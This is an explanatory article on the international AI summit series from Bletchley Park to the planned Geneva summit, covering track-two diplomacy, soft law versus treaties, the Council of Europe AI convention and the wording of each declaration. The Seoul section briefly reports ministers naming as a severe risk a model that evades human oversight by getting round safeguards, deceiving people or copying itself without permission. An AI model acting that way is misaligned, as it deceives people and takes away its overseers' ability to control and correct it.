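# Global AI summits and track-two diplomacy in international AI governance

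## Summits, unofficial talks and treaties: the basic terms

Global AI summits are international meetings at which heads of government, ministers, company executives and researchers discuss the risks and uses of artificial intelligence. The British government held the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023. South Korea, France and India have hosted since then, and Switzerland is due to host in June 2027. No treaty founded the series, and each host chooses its own name and theme. Over the same years, scientists, former officials and company staff from rival countries have met privately to discuss many of the same problems. Diplomats call such private meetings "track two" and official talks between governments "track one".

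| Date | Place | Host | Official name |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1–2 November 2023 | Bletchley Park, England | United Kingdom | AI Safety Summit |
| 21–22 May 2024 | Seoul | South Korea, with the United Kingdom | AI Seoul Summit |
| 10–11 February 2025 | Paris | France, with India | AI Action Summit |
| 16–20 February 2026 | New Delhi | India | India AI Impact Summit |
| 21–22 June 2027 (planned) | Geneva | Switzerland | Geneva AI Summit |
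| 2028 (planned) | United Arab Emirates | United Arab Emirates | 2028 AI Summit (working name) |

The British summit had "safety" in its title, the French one "action" and the Indian one "impact". The Swiss government has chosen the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust" for Geneva. According to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), the theme pairs AI as a source of prosperity with its trustworthy and safe use. Guy Parmelin, the Swiss president, announced in New Delhi on 19 February 2026 that the United Arab Emirates would host a summit in 2028. Hindustan Times' *Switzerland to host 2027 AI Summit in Geneva; UAE in 2028* quotes him as saying that the Emirates would also be a partner for the Geneva summit.

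### Why governments want to coordinate

AI crosses borders more easily than most dangerous technologies. A company can train a model in California and sell access to it in a hundred countries, and a criminal in any of them can use it to write software that attacks a hospital in another. If a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers, set by training, that determine how the model behaves), anyone can copy them and no government can recall them. A country with strict rules is therefore still affected by lax rules abroad.

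Only a handful of companies, nearly all of them American or Chinese, build frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. This makes coordination easier in one way, because an agreement among two governments and perhaps a dozen companies would cover most of the frontier, while a climate agreement has to satisfy far more parties. But most governments have no frontier developer in their territory to regulate, so they have few ways to influence how companies build these models besides diplomacy and controlling access to their markets.

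Fear of falling behind can also keep governments from cooperating on safety. Suppose two governments are each deciding whether to make their companies run slow safety tests before releasing a model. If both require the tests, each gets a benefit of 3; if neither does, each gets 1. If only one does, it gets 0 because its companies lose months to the competition. The outcome then depends on how much the other government gains by racing ahead. If it gains 2, less than it would from joint caution, each government will require the tests as long as it believes the other will, so diplomacy only has to make that belief credible. If it gains 4, each government does better by skipping the tests whatever the other does, and both end up with 1. Talks alone would not change that; it would take inspections and some penalty for cheating. Officials rarely know for certain which situation they are in, and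 rivals may disagree about it.

Experts also disagree about which dangers governments should coordinate against. Some warn that future AI systems could escape human control and even cause human extinction. Others think this alarm is exaggerated and worry that it hides harms people already suffer, such as discriminatory algorithms, deepfakes and the abuse of personal data. *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (roughly "Easy to sign, harder to keep", 2026), an article on the Hungarian business site Portfolio, describes both positions and finds that the two camps agree that AI regulation has become an economic, political and security question.

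### Declarations, soft law and treaties

A declaration, in the summit series, is a text that governments endorse at a summit and that binds them politically but not legally. A government that ignores it may lose face, and other governments may complain, but none can take it to court. Declarations are part of soft law, which consists of written norms that states accept without legal obligation. Guidelines, codes of conduct and most UN General Assembly resolutions are also soft law. A treaty is an agreement that is binding in international law on the states that ratify it.

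A document's title does not settle whether it is a treaty. The United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide*, a glossary from 1999, gives four conditions for a treaty. The parties must intend to create legal rights and duties, they must be states or international organisations with the power to make treaties, international law must govern the agreement, and the agreement must be in writing. Governments often choose the word "declaration" to signal that they do not intend to create legal duties, as they did with the Rio Declaration of 1992. But the Joint Declaration on Hong Kong, which Britain and China signed in 1984, is a treaty.

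States issue the AI summit declarations in writing but do not intend them to create legal duties, so the declarations are not treaties. An AI company's safety pledge is not a treaty either, because companies have no power to make treaties, and firm wording does not turn the pledge into international law.

Soft law can become binding over time. The states that adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948 did not intend it to bind them, but the United Nations guide cites it as a text whose provisions reflected customary international law or acquired that force later. Customary law consists of rules that bind states because states consistently follow them and believe they are obliged to. Such rules usually take many years of practice by many states to form, and the oldest AI summit declaration dates only from 2023.

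### From negotiation to entry into force

One AI treaty already exists on paper, a framework convention that links AI to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, produced it. The Council of Europe (2026) describes the convention as the first legally binding international treaty meant to keep the use of AI consistent with those three values.

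Negotiation ends with adoption, when the negotiating states formally fix the content of the text. In an international organisation, a representative body usually adopts the treaty by resolution. At a conference, two thirds of the states present and voting must agree, unless the same majority has chosen a different rule. The states then authenticate the text, after which no state can change it alone. The Council of Europe's ministers adopted its AI convention in May 2024.

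The next step is signature. The convention opened for signature on 5 September 2024, and the European Union, the United States, the United Kingdom and seven other states signed that day. When a treaty requires later ratification, signing it creates no positive duties under the treaty, according to the United Nations' *Treaty Handbook* (2012). However, the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires a signatory to refrain in good faith, until it ratifies, from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose.

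Ratification is the act by which a state consents to be bound by a treaty, but the word is used for both a domestic step and an international one. Domestically, a parliament or other body named in the constitution approves the treaty, and legislators pass any laws needed to carry it out. Internationally, the government deposits a signed instrument of ratification with the treaty's official custodian, called the depositary. A parliamentary vote without this deposit does not bind the state internationally. There is generally no deadline, so that a state can put its own law in order before other states can hold it responsible for a breach.

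Governments have been slow to ratify the AI convention. In late October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* page listed 21 signatories, including Canada and Japan, which both signed on 11 February 2025, the closing day of the Paris summit. The only ratification listed was by the European Union, which ratified on 15 May 2026 at a ministerial session in Chișinău, Moldova, according to the Council of Europe (2026).

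A treaty begins to bind when it enters into force, and each treaty normally sets its own conditions for this. According to LexBlog, a network of legal blogs, the AI convention must be ratified by five signatories, including at least three member states of the Council of Europe. It then takes effect on the first day of the month after a further three months have passed. The European Union has ratified but is not a Council of Europe member, so four more ratifications are needed, at least three of them from members. If all four arrived on 15 December 2026, the convention would enter into force on 1 April 2027, and only for the five that had ratified.

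Portfolio offers two explanations for the delay. One is the ordinary work of parliamentary votes, consultation among ministries and legal checks. The other is that entry into force would create a Conference of the Parties, a standing meeting of the states bound by the treaty. It could not punish anyone, but it would interpret the text and monitor how members carry it out, and over time it could turn vague wording into shared expectations. Signing alone gives a government the reputation of supporting human rights in AI. The international lawyer Mujib Jimoh, whose analysis Portfolio draws on, calls the result "expressive hard law", meaning a text that has the form of binding law but for now works mainly as a signal.

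Even once in force, the convention would leave its parties considerable latitude. For example, each party may either apply the convention's principles to private companies or take other appropriate measures. Norway has said it will apply the principles, the European Union has said it will do so through its AI Act, and Ukraine has said it will take other measures. A vague treaty may change a government's conduct less than a precise declaration would, even though only the treaty is binding.

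A summit declaration skips nearly all of these steps. Governments endorse the text and the host publishes it. No parliament has to vote, and no depositary collects instruments. Signing a treaty obliges a state not to defeat its purpose, but endorsing a declaration does not. A government that changes its mind has no withdrawal clause to follow. Declarations of this kind also do not belong in the United Nations treaty register, which matters because states cannot invoke an unregistered treaty before any United Nations body. The advantage of a declaration is speed. The European Union took twenty months to go from signing the AI convention to ratifying it, while a summit can produce an agreed text, mostly of shared concerns and intentions, by its closing day.

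### Track one, track 1.5 and track two

The American diplomat Joseph Montville introduced the term "track two" in a 1981 *Foreign Policy* article written with the psychiatrist William Davidson. He used it for unofficial contact between members of hostile groups or nations, which he thought could ease conflicts that official negotiators were badly placed to settle because they had public positions to defend.

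Track one means official talks between governments. At the first dialogue on AI between the American and Chinese governments, in Geneva on 14 May 2024, the delegates were there to present their governments' positions.

Track two means unofficial talks among scientists, scholars, former officials or company staff from different countries that aim to inform policy. In October 2023, shortly before the Bletchley summit, prominent computer scientists from China and Western countries, none of whom spoke for a government, met at Ditchley Park near Oxford and agreed on a joint statement about AI safety.

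Track 1.5 talks fall between the two. Serving officials take part alongside non-officials, but in a private capacity. One example is the Northeast Asia Cooperation Dialogue, which an institute of the University of California founded in 1993. Officials from the foreign and defence ministries of the United States, China, Japan, Russia and South Korea (and North Korea, when it attends) discuss regional security with academics without committing their ministries.

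The track of a meeting depends on the capacity in which people speak and depends little on their rank, so one person could attend all three kinds of meeting in a year. An official at a track 1.5 meeting can try out a compromise that the ministry has not approved. The ministry can then disown it if the other side reacts badly, but the other side cannot rely on it either. An idea from such a meeting has an effect only if it reaches people with authority to act on it. The movement of ideas, texts or people from unofficial talks into official policy is called *transfer*.

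Summits do not belong entirely to one track. Officials negotiate the declaration, which is track one, but executives, academics and campaigners attend the same event. The Swiss Federal Office of Communications also plans a series of preparatory meetings, the "Road to Geneva", open to companies, researchers and civil society as well as governments. This mix does not make a summit track 1.5, because the ministers who attend speak for their governments.

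### Four jobs a venue can do

Any of these meetings, from a ministers' plenary to a private seminar, can build shared understanding, meaning that participants leave with more similar views of what AI systems can do and which dangers deserve attention. Organisers can easily claim this result but can seldom prove it, because governments that read the same news might have converged anyway. Better evidence would be a government adopting a term or judgement it used to reject, soon after a meeting where others argued for it.

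Governments and companies can also make promises at these venues. The value of these promises depends largely on their wording. If a company promises to publish a document by a certain date, anyone can check whether it did. A promise to "cooperate" is so vague that outsiders can hardly tell whether it has been kept or broken.

Some meetings create institutions, meaning bodies with staff and a budget that keep working after the meeting ends. The main example in AI is the safety institute, a state body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks. Britain launched its institute on 2 November 2023, the last day of the Bletchley summit, but the government had announced it a week earlier and might have founded it without the summit.

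The remaining job is to prepare binding rules. States could open a treaty for signature at a summit. Short of that, participants can draft definitions, settle which obligations are technically feasible, and get governments used to language that a later treaty might adopt. International environmental law has often developed in similar stages, though there the first stage was itself a treaty. The Vienna Convention of 1985 set out general aims for protecting the ozone layer, and the Montreal Protocol of 1987 added specific obligations. Some elected politicians already want binding rules on AI. The Brussels Times' *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance* reports that in November 2026 the European Parliament adopted a resolution by 405 votes to 133, with 60 abstentions. It calls for an international agreement on technologies with global security implications,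 modelled on nuclear non-proliferation, but does not oblige any government to start negotiating one.

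## How a summit is hosted, prepared and followed up

The summit series has no charter and no permanent staff. Each host government finds the money for its own summit, invites the guests and leads the drafting of the declaration. The preparation of the Geneva summit is the easiest to follow, because the Swiss government released its planning papers on request. *Austragung eines KI-Gipfels in der Schweiz* ("Hosting an AI summit in Switzerland"; UVEK and EDA, 2026) collects what the ministry responsible for communications (UVEK) and the foreign ministry (EDA) told the Swiss cabinet from June 2025 onwards.

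### Choosing a host

According to UVEK and EDA, there is no formal process for choosing summit hosts, only an informal "troika" of the previous, current and next hosts. A government that wants to host makes its interest known and lobbies the current host.

Albert Rösti, the minister who heads UVEK, expressed Switzerland's interest in hosting a summit at Bletchley Park in 2023 and again in Paris in February 2025. In Paris he said the cabinet still had to discuss the idea, as Swissinfo's *Swiss government minister proposes AI summit in Switzerland* reported. By June 2025 Swiss officials were in touch with their Indian counterparts, and two ministries urged the cabinet to tell India clearly whether Switzerland wanted to host the summit after New Delhi. The cabinet backed the plan on 25 June. In a later paper the ministries noted that they were still waiting for India's official agreement. The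 cabinet repeated its offer on 28 January 2026 and left the final decision to the New Delhi summit, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *AI Summit 2027* (2026). Three weeks later, at that summit, the Swiss president announced that Geneva would host the next one.

The sitting host's agreement was therefore the one that mattered. India had secured its turn in much the same way. Prime Minister Narendra Modi opened the Paris summit with President Emmanuel Macron and announced there that India would host the next one.

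### From safety to action to impact

The host chooses the theme, so it reflects the host's interests. UVEK and EDA told the cabinet that Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, had wanted to draw attention to the speed of AI development and its safety risks. South Korea kept this subject at a smaller summit and gave more attention to AI's benefits. France wanted to promote AI that serves the public interest and to present itself as an innovative technology centre, so the Paris summit emphasised medicine, agriculture and climate. Governments there also competed to promise the most AI investment, with pledges in the hundreds of billions. India built its programme around three "Sutras", or guiding principles, called People, Progress and Planet.

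Hosts' preferences explain only part of the shift. By February 2025 several governments had come to see AI as a race, and the American vice president, JD Vance, said in Paris that his government would do everything to defend its lead. Even if the French government had shared Britain's priorities, it would have had to deal with the same American government.

The Swiss ministries said openly that they wanted to host the summit to show off Swiss AI research, encourage small firms to use AI and protect Geneva's standing as a seat of international organisations. They warned that the United Nations headquarters was trying to move parts of its digital policy from Geneva to New York, and that Gulf and European states were trying to attract international bodies to their own cities. The ministries also wanted to contribute to international AI governance, but the case for hosting would have been fairly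 strong without that.

### Guests, drafts and the days themselves

The host also decides whom to invite. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025) describes how Britain did this. Britain invited ministers from 27 countries and the European Union to the first day at Bletchley Park, and this group endorsed the Bletchley Declaration. On the second day, a smaller group of leaders agreed a separate statement on safety testing. Seoul kept the same guests and format, except that the leaders met online. France, the next host, expected more than 90 countries.

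Officials settle most of a declaration before the ministers arrive. The host's team drafts a text and sends it to the invited governments, whose negotiators propose changes. A negotiator who prepares a summit for a head of state or government is known as a "sherpa". No charter sets who sees a draft, how many rounds of changes there are or what majority is needed. A government that dislikes the final text can refuse to endorse it, and the host can publish it anyway, as France did in 2025 when the United States and Britain declined to sign.

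A summit combines closed sessions among ministers or leaders with a much larger public programme. France set up working groups in the months before the Paris summit and attached outside events to it. At the New Delhi summit, the Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include technology companies, universities and campaign groups, held an official session on monitoring AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. A Singaporean minister and a Microsoft executive gave the keynotes. Such a session can spread ideas among attendees, but the host does not have to include its conclusions in the summit declaration.

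### What the missing secretariat makes easy and hard

A summit without a charter can be organised quickly. Seoul followed Bletchley Park by less than seven months, and nobody had to amend a mandate or pass a common budget. The host can also shape the event to suit its own politics, which gives its leader a reason to put time and prestige into it. Velasco and colleagues argue that this attention helps sherpas get promises from other governments and from companies. They also credit the short gaps between summits, because companies that promised in Seoul to present their safety frameworks by the Paris summit had a public deadline. But they concede that some of these results may be due to unusually determined leaders in Britain and France rather than to the format.

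Summits lose institutional memory because each host's team goes back to other work when its summit ends, and the next host starts with only the notes and contacts it has been given. Nobody is responsible for checking whether last year's promises were kept, and a new host may have little interest in them. The first hosts had officials who knew the safety of frontier AI well, and later hosts may not. The summits have also become less frequent. Almost nine months passed between Seoul and Paris and a year between Paris and New Delhi, and sixteen months will separate New Delhi from Geneva.

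### The Oxford Martin memo

Velasco and colleagues wanted to keep the summits' political momentum and improve their institutional memory. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative at the University of Oxford published their memo shortly before the Paris summit. Its 30 authors include the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, scholars from Chinese institutions, staff of Google DeepMind and Henry de Zoete, who led the British government's work on the Bletchley Park summit. Not every author agrees with every recommendation. The memo divides the design of a summit series into five elements.

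| Element | Options | Recommendation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hosting | Fixed rotation; bids and a vote; rotation among regions; joint hosting | Rotate among regions, with countries in each region bidding, and choose two years ahead |
| Secretariat | Host does the work with a small group; core team that stays for several summits; independent permanent body | Core team that stays, plus the host's own staff |
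| Participants | Host decides; fixed membership by criteria; core members plus the host's guests; open to all | Core group for frontier AI, wider group for public benefits |
| Agenda | Host decides; parallel workstreams; three successive hosts plan together; international steering committee | Three successive hosts plan together, with a roadmap for several years |
| Frequency | Yearly, with working groups in between; about every six months; yearly, with an interim meeting | Yearly, with an interim technical meeting |

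The memo's central recommendation is that the summit series provide a forum devoted to the most capable AI systems. Other forums, such as the G7, the OECD and the United Nations, deal with AI in general, and according to the memo none was devoted to these systems. The memo proposes splitting each summit into two parts, "Track 1" and "Track 2". These names have nothing to do with track-two diplomacy, as governments take part officially in both. In Track 1, leading AI countries negotiate on frontier AI, with the big AI companies present, perhaps as observers. In Track 2, a wider set of countries discusses how AI can serve the public.

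The argument for a small Track 1 is that sixteen parties can agree on something specific more easily than ninety, but its legitimacy is open to question because countries outside the room would have to live with the results. The proposed membership criteria include a country's AI capabilities, its jurisdiction over frontier developers and its regulation. The provisional list includes China, the United States, the European Union, India and the United Arab Emirates, but no African or Latin American country. Only Track 1 members could bid to host, so Geneva could not have hosted unless the members had added Switzerland, even though the proposal also calls for neutral venues that the major AI powers would be willing to attend.

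A secretariat raises similar problems of trust. An existing organisation could house one cheaply, but China does not belong to the OECD and might doubt the neutrality of a secretariat there. A fully independent body would need money and a negotiated mandate. Most such bodies are created by treaty and then organise the meetings, as the United Nations climate secretariat does for the yearly climate conferences. The AI summits already exist and would have to create an institution afterwards. The authors therefore recommended a small core team that could expand later. They worried that heavier rules would put off the leaders whose interest keeps the summits going.

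Under one proposed timetable, governments would name the next three hosts and start building the secretariat within six months. India's turn as host became public within days of the proposal, at the Paris summit, but Switzerland's and the United Arab Emirates' turns were not announced until February 2026.

Velasco, Schuler and colleagues (2026) reviewed the series in July 2026 in *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, an update to an earlier paper with the same main title. They found that participation had grown and the hosts were known through 2028, but governance was still informal, hosts still drove the agenda and the secretariat was still ad hoc. They argue that these weaknesses limit the series' long-term effect on policy. They again argue for the two-part summit, a more durable secretariat, joint agenda-setting and technical meetings, so that a growing public event does not crowd out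 sustained work on frontier AI.

Their description of the series closely matches the Swiss papers. The claim about policy effect is harder to test, because no AI summit series with a secretariat exists for comparison, and the two summits the 2025 memo praises, Bletchley Park and Seoul, managed without one. The lack of a secretariat most plausibly harms the work between summits, and Geneva is the next chance to see how much.

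### Preparing Geneva

When Switzerland won the right to host the summit, it had a city and a year but no programme. In February, Schneider, one of the Swiss officials in charge, told delegates that the focus was still open and that Switzerland would act only as a facilitator (*From New Delhi to Geneva*, 2026). In July, Rösti announced the dates at the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, also in Geneva. On 12 August, the cabinet set the theme and its two priorities and appointed Fabiola Gianotti, the former head of the physics laboratory CERN, as its delegate for the summit (Swiss Federal Council, *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027*, 2026). That left about ten months to prepare the outcomes.

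The main event should cost around 6 million Swiss francs, up from the 5 million that UVEK and EDA first planned. The two ministries estimated that the British summit cost about 43 million francs and the French one 13 million euros before security. The cabinet approved the plan on condition that it needed no extra federal money. UVEK offered 2 million francs and EDA 1.4 million in staff and services, and outside partners or existing federal budgets had to cover the remaining 2 million or so. By their next report, the ministries had pledges of 2.5 million, 1.75 million of it in writing, from cantons, companies, foundations, universities and civil-society groups. Private money is awkward at a summit on governing private companies, and the cabinet has said that sponsors will not influence the agenda or the political results.

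Switzerland is inviting mainly ministers instead of heads of state and government. Rösti has publicly explained that this allows "concrete" discussions among the ministers responsible for AI (cash.ch, 2026). The internal papers focus more on cost. Inviting leaders would add several million francs in security and protocol costs, whereas Geneva routinely hosts ministerial conferences. The ministries accepted that leaders attract attention, noting that Bletchley Park and Paris had drawn far more than Seoul. But attention is a poor measure of results, since Seoul, the quietest summit so far, produced the companies' promise with a deadline.

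At an industry forum in September 2026, Rösti named two aims, to make Switzerland attractive to AI companies and to allow progress in international cooperation. He favoured regulation, but as little as possible. Blick (2026) reported from the same forum that the summit should end in a joint declaration, which governments would develop further a year later, when the Emirates host.

Members of all six groups in the National Council, the larger chamber of the Swiss parliament, found this too modest. On 2 October 2026 they asked the government to put extreme AI risks at the centre of the summit and to aim for verifiable results instead of non-binding declarations of intent, arguing that being a good host was not enough, as Swissinfo's *La Suisse doit placer les risques au coeur du sommet sur l’IA* reported. Gerhard Andrey, a Green member who helped write the demand, later used a column for Inside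 IT to call for an international basis for handling extreme risks, like those for nuclear energy and systemically important banks. He also wants independent testing of models, which developers now largely check themselves, and suggested that Geneva could become for AI what Basel is for banking. That comparison is more modest than it sounds, because the Basel banking standards are themselves soft law that each country turns into its own rules.

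On 13 November, Inside IT's *Bundesrat lehnt ersten Vorstoss zum KI-Gipfel ab* (2026) reported that the government had rejected a separate motion calling for international rules on severe AI risks, though it shared part of the concern. On 19 November, the government said it was ready to accept the cross-party motions, without giving reasons. According to cash.ch's *Bundesrat nimmt Forderung nach Führung bei KI-Sicherheit an*, these would instruct it to work actively in Geneva towards internationally agreed minimum standards for the extreme risks of the most capable models. They would also require it to support an international network for shared safety standards and independent evaluation and verification, and to strengthen Swiss technical infrastructure.

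Andrey sees a real change and says that the government, after some hesitation, now speaks more ambitiously about the summit. But the motions tell it to "work towards" standards, which it could do faithfully and still end up with a declaration of shared concerns. A Swiss motion also binds the government only if both chambers pass it, and the National Council had yet to vote. A draft declaration that names a standard, the governments that will apply it and a date would be a better sign of changed priorities.

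### Keeping track of promises

Someone also has to verify a summit's results. In February 2026, just after the New Delhi summit, Partnership on AI announced in *Building Momentum* that it would track past and future summit commitments, so that anyone could see what governments and companies had agreed and how far they had carried it out. It planned to review progress with others at two meetings in Geneva that summer, but set no date for publishing results. The reports it released in New Delhi were instead about AI assurance, meaning ways of checking that AI systems work as their makers claim.

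The Partnership on AI follows the summits closely, which makes it useful for checking whether commitments are kept, but it is not a neutral auditor. Technology companies founded it and remain members, and some of the commitments are theirs. It also offered to advise the Swiss hosts on what the Geneva summit should achieve, so it could end up judging commitments it helped shape. It cannot require governments to answer its questions.

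In May 2026 the Global Network Initiative, an alliance of companies, human rights groups, investors and academics, ran an online workshop with an Indian university centre and the Swiss Federal Office of Communications. According to the Initiative's *Collective Stewardship* (2026), participants from five regions wanted a public register listing a named owner and a deadline for every summit commitment, with reviews between summits and some independent monitoring. They looked at models such as the Universal Periodic Review, in which United Nations members examine one another's human rights records, and the Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative, which gets countries to disclose payments from oil, gas and mining companies.

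Both of those models have permanent staff, so the question of a secretariat remains. The Swiss officials at the workshop said they wanted continuity and were considering how to institutionalise the series without duplicating the United Nations' work. Participants from Asia suggested that each commitment specify from the outset who is responsible for it and how it will be reviewed, which would require almost nothing from the hosts. Switzerland could ask for this in the first draft it circulates, and the Emirates would then have a list of commitments to start from in 2028.

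## What the four summit declarations say

In May 2026, workshop participants proposed a register of summit commitments. It would need a rule for deciding which sentences of a declaration count as commitments, since most do not. The quickest test is to look at the verb. When governments "affirm", "recognise" or "welcome" something, they state a belief or attitude, which leaves no action to check later. When they "resolve" or "plan" to do something, they announce an action, though the announcement may be weak.

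"Take note of" is weaker still. In 2001 the UN General Assembly decided that in its own documents the phrase expresses neither approval nor disapproval. Summit negotiators do not have to follow UN usage, but most come from ministries that also negotiate at the UN, and they know that using the phrase concedes little.

### Bletchley Park: naming the danger

The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) begins with AI's benefits for health, education, food security and the climate. The governments then affirmed "the necessity and urgency of addressing" familiar concerns such as bias, privacy and human rights, before turning to frontier AI. They expected danger from deliberate misuse and from models that their makers could not keep aligned with human intentions, especially in cybersecurity and biotechnology, and saw potential for "serious,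 even catastrophic, harm". Getting both China and the United States to endorse that sentence was probably the declaration's main achievement.

The governments resolved to work together on AI risks through existing forums, to step up that cooperation on frontier AI, to support a network of scientific research on frontier safety and to keep a global dialogue going. On frontier risks they promised to "identify, understand and as appropriate act". The qualification "as appropriate" applies only to "act", which leaves them discretion over whether to do anything about the risks they identify.

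Each country would write its own risk-based policies, and the governments accepted that these might differ. They held that frontier developers had "a particularly strong responsibility" for the safety of their systems, but only encouraged them to be open about their plans to measure and limit harmful capabilities. The declaration created no new body, and the only date it set was for a further meeting in 2024.

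### Seoul: the most exact wording

Governments agreed on three texts in Seoul in May 2024, and the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces all of them. The leaders of ten countries and the European Union adopted the Seoul Declaration and its annex, a Statement of Intent on safety science, on the first day. Ministers from 27 countries and the European Union agreed on a longer Ministerial Statement the next day.

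The leaders described safety, innovation and inclusivity as "interrelated goals". They supported efforts to create or expand safety institutes but only "noted" the safety pledges that AI companies made at the same summit. In the annex, they expressed a "shared ambition" to develop an international network for safety science. They also said they intended to take steps towards a common scientific understanding of AI safety. These steps "may include" sharing information about models, building joint tests and monitoring incidents, but the wording does not require governments to do any of them.

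The ministers were far more specific, and described two kinds of severe risk. The first is that a model could meaningfully help non-state actors develop or use chemical or biological weapons. The second is that a model could evade human oversight by getting round safeguards, deceiving people, or copying and adapting itself without human permission. The ministers also recognised their role in setting up frameworks to manage the risks of frontier models in their countries, but only for models that are "commercially or publicly available", which excludes models that a company keeps for its own use.

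They also planned to work with companies, academics and civil society to identify thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe without safeguards. For example, a developer might measure how much a model helps an untrained person with the steps of making a pathogen, and a model that scored above the threshold would need stronger protection before release. The ministers' "ambition" was to develop proposals for consideration before the Paris summit.

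This comes closer to a checkable commitment on frontier risk than anything else in the four summits' texts, because it states who will do what by when. But its verbs are weak enough that a working paper no government adopted would have satisfied it.

The ministers devoted two of the statement's three main parts to innovation and inclusivity, including small firms' access to AI resources, low-power chips, retraining and linguistic diversity. The summits' agenda therefore broadened but still included frontier risk.

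### Paris: a different list of priorities

France's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* has six priorities: wider access to AI; open, ethical and safe AI; innovation without market concentration; good effects on work; environmental sustainability; and coordinated international governance. The copy from the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) lists 58 countries, the European Union and the African Union Commission as signatories. A note at the head of Digital Watch's copy (2025) limits the statement to civil uses of AI, "in line with the approach of previous Summits", so the declarations do not cover military AI.

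The Paris declaration has the most definite statement in the series that something was created, saying that "founding members have launched" a platform and incubator for public-interest AI. But the founding members are a smaller group than the signatories, most of whom promised nothing by that statement. The signatories as a whole welcomed an observatory of AI's energy use with the International Energy Agency and saw a need for a network of observatories on jobs. They also reaffirmed their commitment to start a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI, which the UN General Assembly had already agreed to.

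On safety, the governments commended the Bletchley Park and Seoul summits and "noted" the voluntary commitments made there. The word "risk" occurs only in their promise to keep addressing AI's risks to "information integrity", roughly the reliability of what people read and see. The statement does not mention frontier AI or the thresholds that ministers in Seoul had planned to work on, though most of those ministers' governments signed it.

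The thresholds were already missing from a draft of 30 January 2025, so their omission was not a last-minute concession. In *Leaked*, the newsletter Transformer published the draft, which is almost word for word the same as the final statement. It pointed out the missing thresholds days before the summit, but the final statement still left them out. Transformer also reported that Anne Bouverot, who led the French preparations, had dismissed catastrophic risks as "science fiction".

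### New Delhi: taking note

The New Delhi declaration is organised around seven themes, which the Indian hosts called "Chakras". In most of them, the governments describe something AI could do for development and then take note of a voluntary product that can help. These include a charter on access to AI resources, a collection of successful uses for other countries to copy, a library of tools and benchmarks called the Trusted AI Commons, and principles for retraining workers. The copy from the Embassy of India, Belgrade, *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), contains "take note" six times and "voluntary" ten times. In the General Assembly's usage, "take note" expresses neither approval nor disapproval, and the declaration uses it for most of what the summit produced.

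The declaration uses "we will" once, where the governments promise to "work to foster shared understanding" of how AI could serve humanity. It sets no deadline and contains no requests to AI companies. It also contains no commitment to formally adopt frameworks for sovereign AI and cross-border digital infrastructure, although Research ICT Africa's *The India AI Impact Summit established an AI governance agenda of sovereignty* reports that the signatories made one.

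Here too, officials had settled the wording beforehand. The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) is a revised draft that the Council circulated to member governments on 10 February. It matches the final version apart from small corrections and the list of endorsers. India still published the declaration a day late because, its government said, it wanted as many signatories as possible, according to an AFP report in Free Malaysia Today's *Global summit calls for secure, trustworthy, robust AI* (2026). By 24 February, 91 countries and international organisations had endorsed it, the Indian news agency IANS reported in *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026).

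### Severe risk in all four texts

| Text | Endorsers | Words on severe risk from frontier AI | What governments undertook to do about it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | 29 | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" | "intensify and sustain our cooperation" |
| Seoul Declaration, 2024 | 11 | None; developers of frontier AI have a "particular responsibility" | Cooperate on safety research; "note" company pledges |
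| Seoul Statement of Intent, 2024 | 11 | None; general references to AI's "harms" and "risks" | An "ambition" to develop a network for safety science |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, 2024 | 28 | "capabilities that could pose severe risks" | "identify thresholds" and aim for proposals before Paris |
| Paris Statement, 2025 | 60 | None; nearest is "risks of AI to information integrity" | None; "note" earlier voluntary commitments |
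| New Delhi Declaration, 2026 | 91 | None; nearest is "potential security aspects" | None |

Endorsers include international organisations. New Zealand joined the Bletchley Declaration later, in October 2024.

Anda Bologa of the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), a think tank on transatlantic relations, correctly notes that the New Delhi declaration "does not use 'risk' or 'safety' at all". It also doesn't use "safe", "harm" or "frontier". The Bletchley Declaration uses "risk" or "risks" 18 times and "safety" 12 times. Governments could discuss a danger without using these words, but in the New Delhi declaration they did not.

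Bologa slightly misquotes the declaration. She has the governments calling "potential security aspects" important, but they said this of "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects", so even here they asked only for study. In computing, "security" usually means protecting a system from attackers, while AI "safety" also covers protecting people from the system. The governments did not explain which they meant.

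The texts do not support Bologa's further claim that New Delhi was the end of a gradual shift that began in Seoul. The Seoul ministers went further on severe risk than the Bletchley Declaration, and the subject was gone from the Paris draft about eight months later. Both the host and the American administration had changed in between, and the wording cannot show which change mattered more.

### Retreat or wider agenda

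Critics of the shift judge the summits by their original purpose. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, lists the early aims as stronger science on the risks of frontier AI, a venue where companies could present and improve their safety frameworks, and cooperation on risks that cross borders. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, told Transformer that the Paris draft was "wholly devoid of any action to address AI risk". After New Delhi, Amba Kak, co-director of the AI Now Institute, an American research group, told AFP that the agenda was "AI-industry approved", citing the fact that the United States had signed after refusing to in Paris.

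Kak could have found better evidence in the wording of the declarations. At Bletchley Park and Seoul, governments assigned frontier developers a special responsibility for safety. In Paris they left that out but still warned against market concentration, which the largest companies are unlikely to have welcomed. In New Delhi they included neither and recognised the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures".

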